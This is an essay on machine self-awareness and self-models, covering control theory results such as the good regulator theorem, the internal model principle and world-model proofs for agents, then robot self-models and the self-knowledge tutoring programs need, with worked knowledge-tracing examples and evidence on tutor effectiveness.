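The objection is right that the word "self-aware" conveys very little on its own, and its meaning has also changed. Jantsch describes how early work on computers that manage themselves put self-awareness at the bottom of a pyramid of properties, where it supported more advanced abilities such as self-repair. By 2011, Kounev was using the word for the whole set. A buyer would learn more from a list of what a device monitors and what it does as a result. Meertens and colleagues similarly recommend that designers ask what a system needs in order to do a particular task.

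### Being aware of being aware

Another objection is that a system is not really self-aware until it is aware of its own awareness. If every kind of awareness had to meet this condition, the second awareness would need a third, and so on without end. Someone could require only the second, but they should give a reason for stopping there.

Human self-awareness often doesn't include the second level. The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) points out that a hungry person is aware of discomfort in the stomach, which is different from having thoughts about feeling hungry.

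McCarthy prefers "If X happens, I will be aware of Y" to "I am aware that I am aware". This suggests a better test than counting levels, which is whether a system's information about its own awareness affects what it does. Suppose a programmer adds a variable called *aware_of_charge*, which the pump sets to "yes" whenever a reading arrives. No instruction depends on this variable, so the pump behaves as before. The variable *trusted* is also about the pump's awareness of its charge, but when it changes to "no", the pump acts differently.

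The pump could also use McCarthy's form of sentence to represent when it would detect a stuck gauge. If the gauge sticks while the motor is running, the controller will detect this within two hours, but if it sticks while the motor is off, the controller will not detect it until the motor has run again. A pump that could reason with these facts might run its motor for a couple of hours the evening before a heatwave, to check a gauge it was about to depend on.

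A designer can likewise stop adding higher levels of self-awareness when the next one wouldn't improve the system's decisions enough to outweigh its drawbacks. For example, a controller could record how often its calls for inspection were false alarms, and relax its test if too many were. That would be worth adding if the farmer was wasting a lot of trips. Lewis and colleagues describe a similar use for meta-self-awareness, in which a system weighs the benefits and drawbacks of maintaining a level of awareness. Jantsch expects meta-self-awareness in only a few high-end systems.

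### Whose label "self" is

The most serious objection is that the self in these machines exists only in the designer's choice of words. Python programmers conventionally use the name *self* for any kind of object, including invoices. Winfield describes a robot that compares its camera image with a stored picture of itself and signals "that's me!" when they match. It would pass a mirror test, but if somebody replaced the stored picture with one of a teapot, it would give the same signal when its camera showed a teapot.

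The pump's *me* differs from the robot's picture in how the rest of the program uses it. Renaming the variable to *x7* would change nothing, but changing its value to "pump 5" would make the controller run one pump according to the charge of another. The controller's reading must come from the battery that its own motor drains, and a name alone cannot ensure this.

However, the designer still had to make this connection. Lewis and colleagues hold that a system with no way to update its knowledge is merely the product of an expert's programming. By that rule, the pump's belief about its gauge is its own because the pump can update it, but its belief that it is pump 3 is the designer's because the pump can't.

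An engineer could meet this objection by replacing the first line of the program with a trial:

```
turn motor on for one hour
me = the pump whose charge fell
```

If the other pumps are idle and the gauge works, the controller will identify its own name. *Marti-5* states a similar, more general requirement: an agent can build a usable self-model only if it can sense its own state and control some "body" signal. The falling charge is such a signal.

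Whether the trial is an improvement depends on the farm. Jantsch notes that the argument for learned self-knowledge is practical, since designers find it hard to write an accurate self-model in advance. But a pump's name is easy to write in advance, and a correct label works as well as a discovered one. The trial becomes useful if somebody moves the controller to pump 5 and forgets to change the label. The original program would then run pump 5's motor while reading pump 3's battery. If pump 3 were idle, its charge would not fall, and the controller would stop and call for an inspection of pump 3's gauge. The engineer would find nothing wrong there, but would at least know to look for a fault. If pump 3 were also running, its charge would fall as expected, and the controller would not detect the mistake.

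## Whether good control requires a model of oneself

The farm pump needed a self-model because of particular facts about it, such as a gauge that could stick and a radio channel it shared with other pumps. A more general argument, if it worked, would make such details irrelevant. The argument is that good control requires a model of whatever one controls. A machine's body and software are part of what it controls, so any machine that controls itself well must have a model of itself. By this reasoning, an explorer or a car would need a self-model simply because it has wheels to steer.

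### Conant and Ashby's theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that control requires a model. They noted that engineers had regarded making one as optional. They defined a regulator as anything that responds to events to keep the outcome steady.

Imagine a greenhouse with an automatic window. The weather is hot, mild or cold, and the window can be open, half open or closed. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, here the temperatures inside:

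H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulator is the one that keeps the entropy of the outcomes lowest.

Suppose that on cold days the window sometimes closes, which gives 20 degrees, and sometimes stays half open, which gives 14. If 20 degrees is the more common outcome overall, closing the window more often on cold days would make the outcomes less varied. So this window was not the best regulator. By this reasoning, a best regulator produces only one outcome for each kind of weather. If two responses to cold weather both give 20 degrees, the regulator can drop one of them. What remains is a rule with exactly one response to each kind of weather:

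h(hot) = open, h(mild) = half open, h(cold) = closed

Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this rule, or mapping. Someone who knew the rule could work out the weather by looking at the window. But the window contains no information about how weather changes, so they could not use it to predict tomorrow's weather.

The theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators. A window that switched at random between two equally good responses would do just as well without following one fixed rule. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex, so the word "every" in their title is wrong even by their own definitions.

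The mapping can also be constant. If the greenhouse were so well insulated that a closed window kept it at 20 degrees in any weather, the simplest best regulator would always keep the window closed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that such a fixed response is not meaningful evidence of a model. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, because a greenhouse that is always at 5 degrees has zero entropy even though the cold kills the tomatoes.

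Wentworth (2021) wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper might be the most misleading he had ever seen in mathematics. Modeling a system usually means reconstructing its variables and structure from some information about them, but the theorem does not require a regulator to do that. Conant and Ashby partly anticipated this complaint, noting that "model" has so many possible definitions that one could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definition.

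Even a better theorem of this kind might not concern the self. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The hunter's brain is the regulator, the gun and the bird are part of the system it regulates, and the hunter's posture is one of the disturbances. His brain may therefore have to take account of his body, but the theorem does not require it to model itself.

### Heating a cold room

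Control engineers have a more useful result, the internal model principle. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* states, roughly, that a system that adapts to a class of disturbances must contain a part that can generate those disturbances itself.

A heated room shows what this means. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm, so that a negative x means it is too cold. Let u be the heat from the heater and d the effect of the weather. The temperature changes at the rate

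x′ = −x + u + d

with time in hours. If d is −2 and the heater is off, the room settles at 2 degrees too cold.

A simple controller makes the heat proportional to the error, with u = −4x. The equation becomes x′ = −5x − 2, so the temperature stops changing at x = −0.4. The room remains 0.4 degrees too cold because this controller produces heat only when there is an error. Increasing the factor from 4 to 9 would halve the error to 0.2, but no factor would eliminate it.

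An integrator does remove it. This is a stored number, z, that accumulates the error over time:

z′ = 4x

u = −4x − z

The number z stops changing only when x is zero. The heater then has to cancel the weather exactly, so z must be −2 and u must be 2. If the room starts at the right temperature, it cools by about 0.3 degrees in the first half hour and then returns to the right temperature. If the weather becomes colder and d falls to −3, z will also move to −3.

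So z ends up equal to d, even though the controller has no outdoor thermometer. The integrator is a model of the weather in a minimal sense, because z stays constant when the error is zero, just as a constant disturbance does. According to *Regulation without calibration* (2025), an integrator is necessary for regulating against constant signals and often sufficient. For a disturbance that rises and falls every day, the controller would need a part that could oscillate with the same period.

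Conant and Ashby considered control by error a primitive method, because the regulator responds only after something has gone wrong. They give the example of a cow, whose brain makes her generate more heat if her blood cools. Normally her skin detects cold air first, so she can respond before her blood cools. An outdoor thermometer could likewise prevent the room's dip of 0.3 degrees, but it would provide better information about the weather, not about the heater.

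The principle holds only under certain conditions. Sontag points out that some condition is necessary, because a system whose output is always zero contains no model of anything. In the classic version, which Francis and Wonham proved in the 1970s, the controller must keep working when there are changes in the plant, which is everything the controller acts on (here, the heater and the room). Sontag stresses that the controller must stay the same when this happens. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues set out the assumptions of a later version, one of which they find difficult to motivate. In that version too, the model is of the environment that causes the disturbances, so the principle gives no reason to think a controller must model itself.

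### A doorstop with beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, tried to defend the idea that every good regulator has a model. They call a machine a good regulator if, from some starting points, the machine and its environment will always remain within a given set of acceptable states.

An observer can then attribute beliefs to the machine. Suppose a room is always between 18 and 21 degrees when its thermostat has the heating on, and between 20 and 23 when it has the heating off. The observer can interpret the thermostat's "on" state as the belief that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees, and its "off" state as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs change consistently as the machine acts and receives new readings. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps,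 and it does not require the machine to observe everything around it.

Every good regulator has a model in this sense, including a doorstop. Because a doorstop has only one state, the observer can attribute only a single, unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and contrast it with a detective's beliefs, which change with each new clue. They also emphasise that the observer has to choose where the machine ends and what its goal is.

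Their theorem also applies to systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. The model that the theorem provides is still of the environment, not of the system itself. The theorem therefore does not support the general argument for self-models, even in the case where that argument seems most likely to succeed.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

A thermostat has one goal, but Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered agents that can pursue many goals, some of which take many steps. They proved that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind must have learned a world model, by which they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. The term has many meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among them.

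The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a delivery robot often uses a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An outsider who does not know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then push the door 100 times with no more than 50 successes, or turn right and then push it 100 times with more than 50 successes. A competent robot will turn right, since more than 50 successes are very likely. If the outsider raises the limit to 90, it will turn left. The robot will change its choice when the limit is near 70, so the outsider can discover how often the door opens by watching which way the robot turns. By offering similar choices for every action in every state, the outsider can recover the whole model.

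The model may contain errors, but they cannot exceed a certain size:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate that the outsider recovers. The agent can handle goals with up to n successive parts, and δ is its greatest failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For the sticky door, with δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 if n is 10 and at most 0.07 if n is 100. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model.

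Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their method in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a model of the world with a low average error.

An agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover any part of one from its choices, even if it chose perfectly. They assumed that an agent can observe the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions and found that agents that choose partly at random must also contain a world model, although the model an outsider can recover from them is less accurate.

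Whether such a model covers the agent itself depends on what counts as part of the state. If the delivery robot's battery charge is part of the state, a capable robot's model must include how much charge each push uses. The theorem does not require a model of how the robot makes its choices.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A motor that wears out violates the first assumption, and a leg that breaks permanently violates the second, because the robot can't return to the states in which the leg was sound. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the cases in which an up-to-date model of its body would be most useful to a robot.

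The theorem also does not imply that the robot can consult its model. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it for anything else, such as planning. An outsider could work out how sticky the door is from the robot's choices, even if the robot had no way to answer a question about doors.

### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that robots could do without most of this because the world is its own best model. A robot that needs to find a chair can look for it, while a stored map may be out of date and takes a lot of computation to keep accurate. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. He built each of them from many simple activities that ran in parallel and connected directly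 to sensors and motors, without a central description of the world.

One of his robots, Herbert, collected empty soda cans. *"Herbert" the Collection Machine* describes it as a mobile robot with an arm, a laser scanner and a set of slow 8-bit processors. One of Herbert's activities drove it up to a can. The arm's program monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning, without receiving a message from the driving activity that it had arrived. The hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, so it would also have closed on a can somebody held out to it.

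Herbert also checked the state of its body instead of storing a record of what it was doing. Its arm could detect from the wheels whether the robot had stopped. This required a little self-monitoring but hardly any self-model. Herbert is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a robot needs a model of itself to do useful work in a changing environment.

But Herbert's wheels would also stop if a motor failed, and the arm would then reach for a can that wasn't there. Herbert kept no record of its intentions or its past, so it could not have reported which offices it had visited.

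Brooks rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI, but not all internal representation. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes him as explaining this and calling criticism to the contrary invalid. His robots are also compatible with the theorem about world models, because the theorem concerns agents that can achieve many different goals over many steps. Herbert did one job, mostly by reacting to what its sensors detected at the time.

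### The machine's own body

The other half of the general argument is that a machine's body is part of what it controls. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that a robot's world model must therefore include the robot. For each action, the model has to predict what will happen around the robot and whether the robot will still be able to act and recover afterwards. Before going down a slope, for example, a robot needs to predict whether its motors are strong enough to bring it back up.

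It is plausible that a robot that plans needs a model of itself, though its designer could measure the motors and supply the result. A robot needs to learn about its own body mainly when the body might change. Even then, it can sometimes manage without a model of the change.

The heated room is a good test of this if one counts the heater as the controller's body. Let b be the heater's strength, which is 1 when the heater is intact:

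x′ = −x + bu + d

Suppose half the heating elements burn out, so b falls to 0.5, and d stays at −2. The simple controller leaves the room 0.67 degrees too cold instead of 0.4. With the integrator, the error still disappears, because the stored number z goes to −4, which doubles the command to the heater and makes up for the damage.

The controller has compensated for damage to the heater without representing it. If the heater were intact and the weather twice as cold, z would also be −4. z combines the state of the machine with the state of the world, and the controller cannot separate them.

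This is harmless as long as burnt-out elements and a cold night call for the same response, but only burnt-out elements call for an electrician. Also, if the largest possible command is 3, the damaged heater can supply only 1.5 units of heat, and the room will remain half a degree too cold however far z falls. A controller with a separate estimate of b, which would be a self-model, could predict this shortfall before a cold night and warn somebody.

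An integrator also can't correct for every kind of damage. Suppose the heater is a heat pump that can warm or cool the room, and an electrician connects it the wrong way round. Then b is −1. As the room gets colder, the controller increases its heating command, which cools the room further. To correct for this, the controller would have to run the pump briefly, measure the effect and record whether to reverse its commands. The electrician could do the same test instead, and then the controller wouldn't need the record.

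In 2006, the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that learned the structure of its whole body. It started without a description of how its parts fitted together. It moved its joints, measured how its body tilted, and generated several models that could explain the measurements. It then chose a movement for which the models predicted different results, so that the outcome would eliminate some of them. Once it had a good model, it used the model to work out how to walk. When the researchers shortened one of its legs, it revised the model and found a different way of walking.

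The researchers compared this robot with versions that chose their test movements at random, and the random versions were less likely to discover the right structure. This is evidence that the robot's method is a better way to learn a self-model, but it doesn't show that a robot needs a self-model to recover from damage, because the comparison didn't include a robot without one.

In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues described a six-legged robot that could recover from leg damage without working out which leg was damaged. Beforehand, the researchers had used a simulation of the intact robot to produce a large collection of gaits, with a predicted speed for each. After the damage, the robot tried a promising gait and measured its speed. If the gait was slow, the robot lowered its predictions for similar gaits and tried a different one. It could find a gait that worked in less than two minutes.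 The collection of gaits was still a self-model, since it contained predictions about the robot that the robot used and revised.

The argument is weaker for software. A heating controller does not usually control its own program, so it does not need a model of that program. A program with a metacognitive loop does control part of its own learning, but the grid program did this using a few expectations about its rewards.

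### McCarthy's fish

A fish is an excellent controller because it keeps its course in moving water with a body that grows throughout its life. If the theorem about world models applied to fish, an outsider could in principle recover a model of the water and the tail from the fish's choices, but the fish itself could not examine this model.

Amir and colleagues borrowed a comparison from a 1996 paper by McCarthy, in which a fish swims well even though it cannot review its swimming, take instruction or design a better fish. Swimming well therefore doesn't require any of these abilities, though each would be useful for a different reason.

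To review its swimming, a robot needs a record of its movements and their results, which it could search for strokes that preceded a loss of speed. This does not require explicit self-awareness, because a learning program can go through stored experiences automatically. The claim is only that the robot would swim worse without the record. To test this, an engineer would have to compare the robot with one that learns only while swimming.

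Taking instruction requires more. If an instructor says "bend your tail less when you turn", the robot has to connect "your tail" with its own tail motor and know how far it currently bends its tail. The University at Buffalo's notes on Brooks make a similar objection to his approach, that taking advice requires concepts and therefore representations. If the instructor could adjust the tail with a dial on a remote control, the robot would need only a stored setting. But a robot whose job includes following spoken corrections needs a self-model. If its job is just to swim, instruction may help it swim better, and its owner may insist on being able to correct it even if it already swims well enough.

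A system can design a better fish without a model of itself. It needs a model in which it can lengthen the tail and predict the effect on speed, but the model can be of any fish. A swimming robot could improve the model with measurements of its own swimming, so self-knowledge might lead to a better design. The robot also needs to know whether a new tail will fit the motor of the robot that will use it, so it needs to know about its own motor only if it is designing the tail for itself.

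## What a conventional tutoring program needs to know about itself

A conventional tutoring program may need to know a lot about its student but little about itself. People wrote or checked its lessons, answers and hints in advance. The chemistry program McCarthy had in mind in 2004 would have been of this kind, and such programs still teach hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren.

### The parts of a tutor

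*Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIEd)* (2021) lists three traditional parts of a tutoring program. The domain model contains the subject matter, such as the rules for balancing a chemical equation. The student model is a running estimate of what a student knows. The pedagogical model selects the next step, such as a harder problem. Later designers added other parts, including one for communication. None of these parts is designed to describe the tutoring program itself.

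*In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, describes one such program, the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, which hundreds of American schools were using at the time. The tutor selects problems for each student, marks every step, gives hints on request and responds to common errors with a message.

Even a conventional tutoring program needs a little self-knowledge. If a student asks for help twice on the same step, the second hint should normally reveal more than the first, so the program has to record which hint it has given. It also has to record which problems it has set, or it might keep setting the same one. These records of its own actions are a small self-model. It is harder to say whether the program also needs to know how reliable it is, why it teaches as it does, and how the student sees it.

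### One wrong answer

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, is a common student model. As *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) explains, it treats each skill as either learned or unlearned. The tutor cannot observe which, so it stores the probability that the student has learned the skill and revises it after every answer. It also needs the probability that a student who knows the skill will slip and answer wrongly, and the probability that a student who doesn't know it will guess correctly.

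Suppose the tutor puts the chance that a student can balance equations at 0.4. The chance of a slip is 0.1 and the chance of a lucky guess is 0.2. She gets a problem wrong, which could have happened in two ways:

- She knows the skill and slipped: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
- She does not know it and failed to guess: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

The total chance of a wrong answer was therefore 0.52, and the part of it in which she knows the skill is 0.04. The new estimate is 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08. In general, if P is the old estimate, the rule in *Frac-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny* (2026) for a wrong answer amounts to

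P(known | wrong) = P × slip / (P × slip + (1 − P) × (1 − guess))

If she had got the problem right, the same reasoning would have raised the estimate to 0.36 / 0.48, or 0.75.

The tutor then allows for the chance that she learned the skill from the problem. If that chance is 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.08 to about 0.17.

All these numbers are meant to describe the student, but the chance of learning also depends on the tutor. If the designer replaced a confusing explanation with a clear one, students would learn from more of the problems, and the correct value for that chance would go up. The value combines how quickly students learn with how well the tutor teaches, and the tutor cannot separate the two.

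### A tutor that marks some answers wrongly

So far the tutor has marked every answer correctly. Suppose instead that it misreads some of the formulas students type and mismarks 10 per cent of answers at random, marking some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right.

A student who knows the skill can now get a "wrong" mark by slipping and being caught (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) or by answering correctly and suffering from a marking error (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). Her chance of a "wrong" mark is therefore 0.18. For a student who does not know the skill, it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. After a "wrong" mark, the correct estimate is

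0.4 × 0.18 / (0.4 × 0.18 + 0.6 × 0.74) = 0.072 / 0.516 = 0.14

A tutor that didn't account for its own errors would arrive at 0.08, which is too pessimistic, so a tutor seems to need a number for how often it makes mistakes.

But the designer could get the same result by changing two numbers already in the program. If she sets slip to 0.18 and guess to 0.26, the ordinary rule for a wrong answer gives 0.072 / 0.516 again. After a "right" mark, both methods give 0.68. The two programs will therefore have the same estimate after any series of marks, although only one contains information about its own marking.

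This use of slip and guess fits their definitions. *StanBKT* (2026) defines slip as the probability of an incorrect *observed* response from a student who has mastered the skill. A tutor observes an answer only through its own marking, so slip should include marking errors. A designer who estimated slip and guess from a large record of past marks might get values close to 0.18 and 0.26 without finding out that the program marked badly.

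A separate estimate is more useful if the error rate varies. Suppose half the questions are multiple choice, which the tutor always marks correctly, and the other half require typed formulas, which it mismarks 20 per cent of the time. The average error rate is still 10 per cent, but after a "wrong" mark the correct estimate is 0.08 for a multiple-choice question and 0.20 for a typed formula. A tutor with a single setting for slip and guess would calculate 0.14 in both cases.

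The designer can fix this too, by storing one pair of numbers for each type of question, but only if she knows in advance how the error rate will vary. For example, an update to the software that reads formulas might introduce a fault that triples the error rate overnight. The tutor could respond by re-estimating slip and guess from the latest marks, but it would then be treating its students as if they had suddenly become careless. Like the heating controller that could not separate a broken heater from cold weather, it would have one number for two different problems, so it might assign more practice when the software needs repair.

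Nobody could tell these problems apart from the marks alone, because careless students and a faulty reader could produce the same marks. Somebody would have to check a sample of the marking by hand, or the tutor would have to set some questions for which it already had the correct marks. The tutor could then keep a separate estimate of its own error rate and use that estimate to decide when to call for help.

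The other reason to keep a separate estimate is that a head teacher, for example, may ask how often the program mismarks her students' work. She can't work this out from a slip of 0.18 alone, because half of it comes from the students.

### How the student sees the tutor

Amir and colleagues included automated tutoring among the tasks they expected to require self-awareness. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

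1. What a tutor should do depends largely on the student's state.
2. The student's state depends largely on how she perceives the tutor's state.
3. Therefore the tutor should take account of its own state, of what it knows, and of what it believes the student thinks it knows.

The first premise is the reason for having a student model. The second is true of only part of the student's state. Her knowledge of acids does not change when she decides that the program is stupid, but her effort may. *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans* (Baker, 2016) discusses students who "game" a tutor, exploiting the way it works to get through the problems without learning. A student might ask for hints until one of them contains the answer. If a designer adds a countermeasure, some students will find a way around it. These students have formed a view of how the tutor works, and that view strongly affects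 what they do.

Baker also points out that an encouraging message may be less encouraging the twelfth time. To avoid repeating it too often, the tutor needs to know how many times it has already sent the message. A counter is enough, and this too is a record of the tutor's own actions.

However, the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, because the tutor could estimate the effect of the student's opinion without representing what the opinion is about. Suppose the student model includes a variable called *trust*, which goes up when the student follows a hint and down when she ignores one. When trust is low, the tutor shows its working in full. This variable describes the student, so the tutor can respond to her opinion of the tutor without representing itself.

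Suppose two students are asked to balance the reaction of hydrogen with oxygen. One types the correct answer, 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O, but the tutor misreads it and marks it wrong. The other types H₂ + O₂ → H₂O, which the tutor correctly marks wrong, but he is sure he is right. Both students stop following hints, and *trust* falls to the same level for each. The first student needs an apology and a corrected mark, and explaining her supposed mistake would make matters worse. The second needs to be told that his equation has two oxygen atoms on the left and only one on the right.

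The tutor cannot choose between these responses from *trust* alone. It also needs an estimate of how likely its own mark is to be wrong. This is a gap in the reply, but usually a small one in a conventional tutor, because people have checked the answers in advance. The designer can reasonably assume that a student who disagrees is mistaken, and provide a button for reporting the exceptions. The reply becomes weaker as errors become more common, for example in a tutor that generates its own answers.

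The last part of the conclusion concerns what the student thinks the tutor knows. A student who works on paper and types only her final answer may assume that the program has seen her method, and then be puzzled when it offers a hint about a step she has already done. A permanent notice that the program receives only what she types would prevent this misunderstanding without the program having to represent her beliefs. The program would need to represent students' beliefs if it had to decide which of them should see the notice.

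The workshop's argument therefore supports giving a tutoring program some information about its own actions, and about its reliability if that varies. It does not show that the program needs explicit self-awareness, since a few fixed rules are enough to use all this information.

### Telling students what the tutor assumes

Students may be entitled to know a toring program's assumptions, even if the program can teach well without examining them. Schubert wanted agents to disclose their assumptions, and notes that people consider this transparency crucial for trusting an agent. He adds that a conversation is more natural when each side understands the other's capabilities and limitations.

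Suppose the tutor moves a student back to an easier lesson after one wrong answer, and she protests that it was a typing mistake. The decision depended on the assumption that students who know the skill slip on only one problem in ten. If the tutor showed her that assumption, she could reply that she mistypes more often than that and ask for another try.

Some tutors already show students the program's estimates about them, in what Baker calls open learner models. A tutor could also disclose its assumptions by inserting the current values of slip and guess into a prepared sentence. It would then be using information about its own reasoning to choose what to say, but it would still need no general reasoning ability.

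A prepared sentence can also be misleading. With slip set to 0.18, the tutor might tell the student that people who know this skill get 18 per cent of the problems wrong. They get 10 per cent wrong, and the other 8 per cent comes from the tutor's marking errors. The adjusted numbers work well for estimating what the student knows, but they don't accurately explain why the tutor reached its estimate. A tutor that has to explain its estimates may therefore need a separate rate for its own marking errors, even if a tutor that only teaches does not.

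The student might also ask a question that isn't about a single number, such as whether the tutor would have moved her back if she had got the last problem right. The tutor can answer by running its update as if she had, which gives 0.75 instead of 0.08, and checking which lesson it would have chosen. A designer can plan for a handful of such questions, so only a tutor that had to answer whatever its students asked would need explicit self-awareness.

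### Programs that used or needed a record of their own methods

Cycorp's KRAKEN was roughly the reverse of a tutor, since it questioned people to learn from them. Amir and colleagues report that its early versions had no record of why they were asking a question and did not clearly distinguish the current conversation from their general knowledge, so they could not connect a question with those before and after it.

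A tutor that asked questions in this way would be exhausting. But the designer of a conventional tutor usually knows why each question is there and can order them sensibly beforehand. KRAKEN was adding to an enormous collection of knowledge about the world, and nobody could write out its conversations in advance. KRAKEN is good evidence that a program needs a record of its own questions when it makes them up as it goes along, but weaker evidence that a program needs one when it selects from a fixed list.

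In the 1970s, Tim O'Shea developed a tutor for quadratic equations that not only kept a record but could also change the rules that made up its teaching strategy. It tried a change on a group of students, compared their results with those of earlier students, and kept the change if it seemed to help. In McCarthy's terms, the rules were observable as well as obeyable.

This is a strong case of useful self-knowledge, but the program did not need to run the experiments itself. Baker describes how researchers have improved ASSISTments, a widely used mathematics tutor, through hundreds of randomised experiments. They have tested, for example, whether hints work better as text or video. People choose what to test and interpret the results, so the only information the tutor needs is which version to show each student.

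Experiments on teaching also require many students. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation in test scores, an experimenter needs about 1,600 students on each version. A program in a single school could spend years testing a few of its rules. A program with hundreds of thousands of students could test them much faster, but the company running it can probably afford to employ somebody to analyse the results.

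William Clancey found that a program also needs to represent its own strategy in order to explain it. In the late 1970s he built GUIDON, which taught medical students using the rules of MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections. One of MYCIN's rules about meningitis checked whether the patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic. This order prevented MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but nothing in the program recorded that reason, so GUIDON could show students the rule but could not explain the order. In a later program, NEOMYCIN, Clancey and his colleagues stated the diagnostic strategy separately so that a tutor could teach it.

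SHRDLU needed little self-model to explain why it had moved a block, because it recorded which goal each move served. MYCIN recorded which rules it had used, but not why its authors had written them that way. A program can correctly explain only what someone has represented in it.

A designer could avoid Clancey's problem by writing an explanation next to each rule. This would work well in a tutor whose rules never changed. A tutor like O'Shea's might change a rule but leave the old explanation in place, and students would then get an explanation of a strategy the tutor no longer used. Such a tutor would have to generate its explanations from its current rules.

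### Students who practise without progress

ASSISTments normally keeps giving a student problems on a skill until she gets three right in a row. This works well for students who know the skill. If they slip one time in ten, they need fewer than four problems on average. But a student who doesn't know the skill, isn't learning it and guesses correctly one time in five needs an average of 155 problems to get three right in a row.

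Researchers call this wheel-spinning, which Beck and Gong, cited in *Avoiding Help Avoidance* (2020), define as struggling with a topic for an excessively long time without mastering it. They connected it with losing interest and with gaming the tutor. According to *Ten Years of Research on Intelligent Educational Games* (2018), one study found that up to 10 per cent of the students practising a skill were wheel-spinning. The researchers behind the games developed a rule for when to stop teaching a skill, which works with any probabilistic student model. They report that it could identify most of these students and end their practice on that task.

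Detecting wheel-spinning resembles the metacognitive loop. The tutoring program predicts that practice will lead to progress, detects that it has not, and responds by changing the task or calling a teacher. It does not have to determine whether the student or the lesson is the cause. For this one student the cause may not matter, because ten more problems of the same kind are unlikely to help either way.

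The cause of a stall affects what the tutor should do for the next student. If 3 out of 30 students stall on a lesson about acids and 15 out of 30 stall on a lesson about reaction rates, the second lesson is probably flawed, or students are reaching it too early. A tutor that counted how many students stalled on each lesson could offer the thirty-first student a different lesson on reaction rates.

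The tutor would react faster than a teacher who reads the same counts at the end of the week, but it might drop a good lesson because an unusually weak class took it first.

### How well simple tutors teach

Conventional tutors can teach without much self-knowledge. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reviewed 50 controlled evaluations and found a median gain over ordinary teaching of 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely students' scores are spread). That is enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th.

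Newer reviews with stricter requirements have found smaller gains. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 randomised experiments on 11 tutoring programs in American schools. The average gain was 0.27 standard deviations, which would take an average student to about the 61st percentile.

| Results included | Average gain, in standard deviations |
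|---|---|
| All | 0.27 |
| Standardised tests | 0.20 |
| Tests immediately after the tutoring | 0.46 |
| Tests at the end of the school year | 0.16 |
| Tutoring that lasted over six months | 0.11 (not statistically significant) |

Half of the 77 results came from one reading tutor, and the studies date from 2011 to 2022. Leite and colleagues recorded eight kinds of support from the tutors, such as hints, explanations, worked examples and motivational messages. None of these requires a tutor to know anything about itself beyond what it has already shown the student.

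*A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* (Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau et al., 2025) examined 28 studies with 4,597 students. It found generally positive effects, but they were smaller when intelligent tutors were compared with simpler tutoring programs instead of ordinary teaching. Some of the benefit of an "intelligent" tutor may therefore come from things any tutoring program can do, such as marking answers immediately.

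The best recent large-scale evidence is from India. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested the Mindspark program in government schools in Rajasthan. They randomly assigned 40 schools, with about 6,500 students, to use it during some of their normal mathematics and Hindi lessons, and 40 others to continue as before. After 18 months, the students with Mindspark were ahead by 0.22 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.20 in Hindi. Students in the other schools learned little in that time, so these gains equalled about half of their total progress in mathematics and two-thirds in Hindi.

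Mindspark's main advantage was its information about the students. The average eighth-year student was working at a fourth-year level, and some were at a second-year level. A teacher following a textbook could not suit them all, but Mindspark tested each student and started at that student's level. The gap between the students' level and their school year may also explain why scores in the schools' own exams did not improve, since those exams tested material years ahead of what many students were learning.

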